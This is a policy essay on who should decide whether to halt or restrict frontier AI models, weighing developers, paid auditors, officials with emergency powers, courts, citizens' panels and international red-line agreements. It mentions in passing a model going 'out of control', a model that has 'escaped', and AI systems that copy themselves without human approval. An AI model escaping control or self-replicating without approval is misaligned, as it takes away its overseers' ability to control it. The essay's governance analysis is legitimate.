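### Companies and the auditors they pay

Developers have the best claim to decide if the criteria are knowledge and speed. They have the model, its training records and the people who built it. They can also switch the model off in minutes, without going to a judge, on a suspicion that would not meet an official's burden of proof.

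Developers gain the most from releasing an AI system. Suppose a 90-day halt would cost a developer $5 billion in profit and its customers another $5 billion in lost benefits, while the feared disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm. For society as a whole, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of disaster in those 90 days is above 1%. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If that is $100 billion, a halt makes financial sense for them only if the chance is above 5%. If the chance is between 1% and 5%, shareholders therefore gain on average from a release even though it is a net loss for society.

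An executive who believes that a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month may see little point in stopping alone, even if they care about more than money and a disaster could kill them and their family. This is the best argument for letting companies decide together. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the leading developers to coordinate to slow the development of frontier AI. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

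It is strange for legislators to ask the companies they regulate to slow down together, though one state can't slow an industry whose developers work elsewhere. An agreement among competitors to release fewer products could also break antitrust law, and outsiders would struggle to tell a safety pact from a cartel. A public body should at least approve the terms of any such agreement and check that the companies keep to them.

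Outside auditors are meant to know what a developer knows but have less to gain from a release. Under the Frontier Act, licensed assessors could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. But the auditor's job is getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasoning is harder to understand.

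The developer would still choose and pay its assessor. Credit-rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The problem could be worse in AI, because there are only about five leading developers. An assessor that angered one of them could lose a fifth of its possible clients.

The Frontier Act tries to counter this by requiring assessors to show that they are independent of the industry. They could lose their licences if they failed to identify inadequate safeguards in models they verified. But the bill would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Few firms might take the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But it would also mean that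 an assessor that was merely careless could lose its licence without having to pay damages to victims.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants federal rules for AI, would have the government do the first assessments. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet. Government-approved private assessors could gradually take over, but the government would keep the authority to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent while there are so few developers.

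One proposed framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Legislators could therefore weaken the rule by underfunding the centre, without repealing it. If developers instead had to wait for the evaluation to finish, the same staff shortage would block releases indefinitely. A fixed deadline that officials could extend once, with written reasons, would avoid both problems.

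### Officials with emergency powers

Officials can compel a company to stop, and they answer to voters, at least indirectly, so they have a better claim than executives or auditors to decide how much danger the public should accept. It is much less certain that they know enough to tell whether a particular model exceeds that limit.

The Frontier Act would give most of the technical work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint without the Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill authorises no special funding or hiring powers for the office, although its rules on developers' safety frameworks would be due within 180 days. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order but can ignore the advice, so a politician could issue an order that the government's main expert opposes or refuse to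 issue one that the expert recommends.

The Commerce Department also exists partly to promote American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and moved the safety work to a separate regulator. Officials can also have personal ties to the industry. Lau and colleagues report that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Trump lobbied the board directly before it reinstated him.

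Officials can also be too cautious. In the earlier example, society should halt the model if the chance of disaster is above 1%. An official who expects blame for a disaster but not for a delayed medicine might count only a tenth of the $10 billion cost of halting it, and so halt it at 0.1%. Industry lobbying pushes officials the other way, so it is hard to say in general which mistake they will make. Requiring officials to publish their estimates of the danger and the cost of halting would make either bias easier to spot.

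The greater worry is that officials will abuse emergency powers. Cato expects fear of AI to tempt them to claim these powers before there is an emergency, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a warning. Michigan and Pennsylvania limited their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

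Cato proposes four limits on governors' emergency powers over AI. A governor should need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. The declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days. It should also expire after a fixed term, and each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures should specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

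The Frontier Act's federal order meets some of these conditions. It expires, needs a new finding for each renewal and restricts only the activities it names. It normally also covers modified versions of the named model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs. But Congress never has to approve it. A Secretary could keep a model off the market for years by renewing the order every 90 days, and could pressure a company with a provisional order whose evidence no judge had examined. Requiring Congress to approve the second renewal would preserve the speed of the first order while preventing one official from making it a nearly permanent ban.

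Cato's demand for independent findings is hard to meet in practice. The people who first notice that a model is out of control will usually work for the developer, as they did in July, and an outside body can't verify their warning without the same records. Cato also suggests tying emergency powers to particular kinds of incident, such as a disruption of the power grid by AI. That would work for a spreading cyberattack, but a pathogen might kill thousands of people before anyone could verify its source. Governors need a way to act briefly on uncertain evidence, so a short time limit on their powers matters more than a strict trigger.

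The Frontier Act would probably leave these state powers in place. It would block new state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but would preserve general laws that don't target AI developers. A governor who disagreed with the Secretary of Commerce might still declare an emergency.

### Courts, legislatures and citizens' panels

Judges don't sell AI products, and federal judges don't run for election. They can also act quickly, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. But judges don't monitor AI models, so they can't act until someone brings a case, and then they depend on what each side shows them. A judge who has to choose between a developer's experts and the government's may have little basis for preferring either.

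Whether officials can act before a judge rules affects who bears the risk of a mistake. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to persuade a judge before it can halt a release, so the public bears the risk while the judge is deciding. Under the Frontier Act, the Secretary acts first, and the developer bears the burden until a judge can intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would also let officials act first when existing safety standards have not kept up with an imminent threat, but with prompt judicial review. That seems better when the feared harm is irreversible and the order is short. Congress could improve the Frontier Act by letting a judge examine the evidence after one or two weeks instead of six.

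None of these people is well placed to decide how probable a catastrophe must be to count as an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the phrase leaves unspecified. That is a value judgement, and a legislature has the authority to make it. Legislators have so far preferred words such as "material" and "imminent" to numbers, perhaps because they do not want to defend a specific number of acceptable deaths in an election.

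A citizens' panel could help politicians decide whether the line has been crossed. In 2016 and 2017, Ireland had a panel of 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by a judge, spend five weekends hearing evidence about abortion from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. Most of the panel recommended a more liberal law, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters agreed to repeal the constitutional ban. Politicians had avoided the question for decades, and the panel gave them a reason to act.

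A citizens' panel on AI could decide in advance how much risk should justify shutting down a model, and what benefits might justify accepting more risk, but it couldn't meet in time to decide whether to shut down a model that had just escaped. Its members would need to know how likely developers think a disaster is, how well safeguards work and what people would lose by waiting. Much of that information is secret. Members could sign confidentiality agreements, but other citizens would then have to trust the panel's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. The organisers would also influence the result by choosing which experts the panel heard, and experts on AI risk disagree far more than doctors do about how a pregnancy develops.

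### Decisions that expose people elsewhere

Each of these deciders answers to at most one country or group of countries, but a pathogen or cyberattack can spread to any country. The Frontier Act's definition of catastrophe doesn't mention nationality, so the Secretary of Commerce could act on a danger to 60 people in Kenya. But Kenya's government would have no right to request an order, take part in the hearing or challenge a decision to do nothing.

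Foreign governments may lack the information they need to object. Conner asks whether the Trump administration's unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute, whose results for Astra were much less reassuring than OpenAI's, could lose early access to American models.

The more countries that can each permit a dangerous model, the more likely it is that at least one will do so by mistake. Suppose companies in ten countries could release a model that every government ought to stop, and each government has a 95% chance of stopping it. If their decisions are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one lets it through. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Giving every government a veto would cause the opposite problem. If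 each had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, at least one of the ten would block it about 40% of the time. Requiring a majority to agree would greatly reduce both kinds of mistake, if governments could accept being outvoted.

CSIS finds that countries, like American states, still disagree on key definitions and on which models to cover, and that such details have often been a serious obstacle to legislation.

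The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree first on a few things AI must never do, with strong means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it at launch, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and some employees of leading AI companies. The organisers' suggestions include bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, the use of AI for mass surveillance, and systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

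The call leaves governments to choose the red lines. This let people with very different fears sign it, but it postponed the hardest part. Almost everyone can oppose AI control of nuclear weapons. But a ban on self-copying would need a definition that separates an escaping model from ordinary software that makes backups, and a ban on mass surveillance would have to bind the governments that do it.

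Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that week that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He was objecting to global governance in general rather than to this call in particular, but an agreement would achieve little without the country where many of the leading developers work.

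Supporters answer that rival governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, though those treaties offer evidence for both sides. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons in the 1970s, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked much better, partly because only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available. AI resembles the second case in that few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But there is no obvious substitute for a more capable model, and a finished model is far easier to copy than a chemical plant.

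Even with inspectors, someone would have to declare that a country had allowed a company to cross a red line. When nuclear inspectors find a violation, their agency's board can refer it to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any response. If an AI treaty copied that arrangement, the governments with the most advanced developers could block action against themselves. A treaty could instead let an independent technical body publish its findings without a vote, so other countries would at least know of the danger.

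A month before the call's deadline, Britain's prime minister had still only promised to seek an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI.
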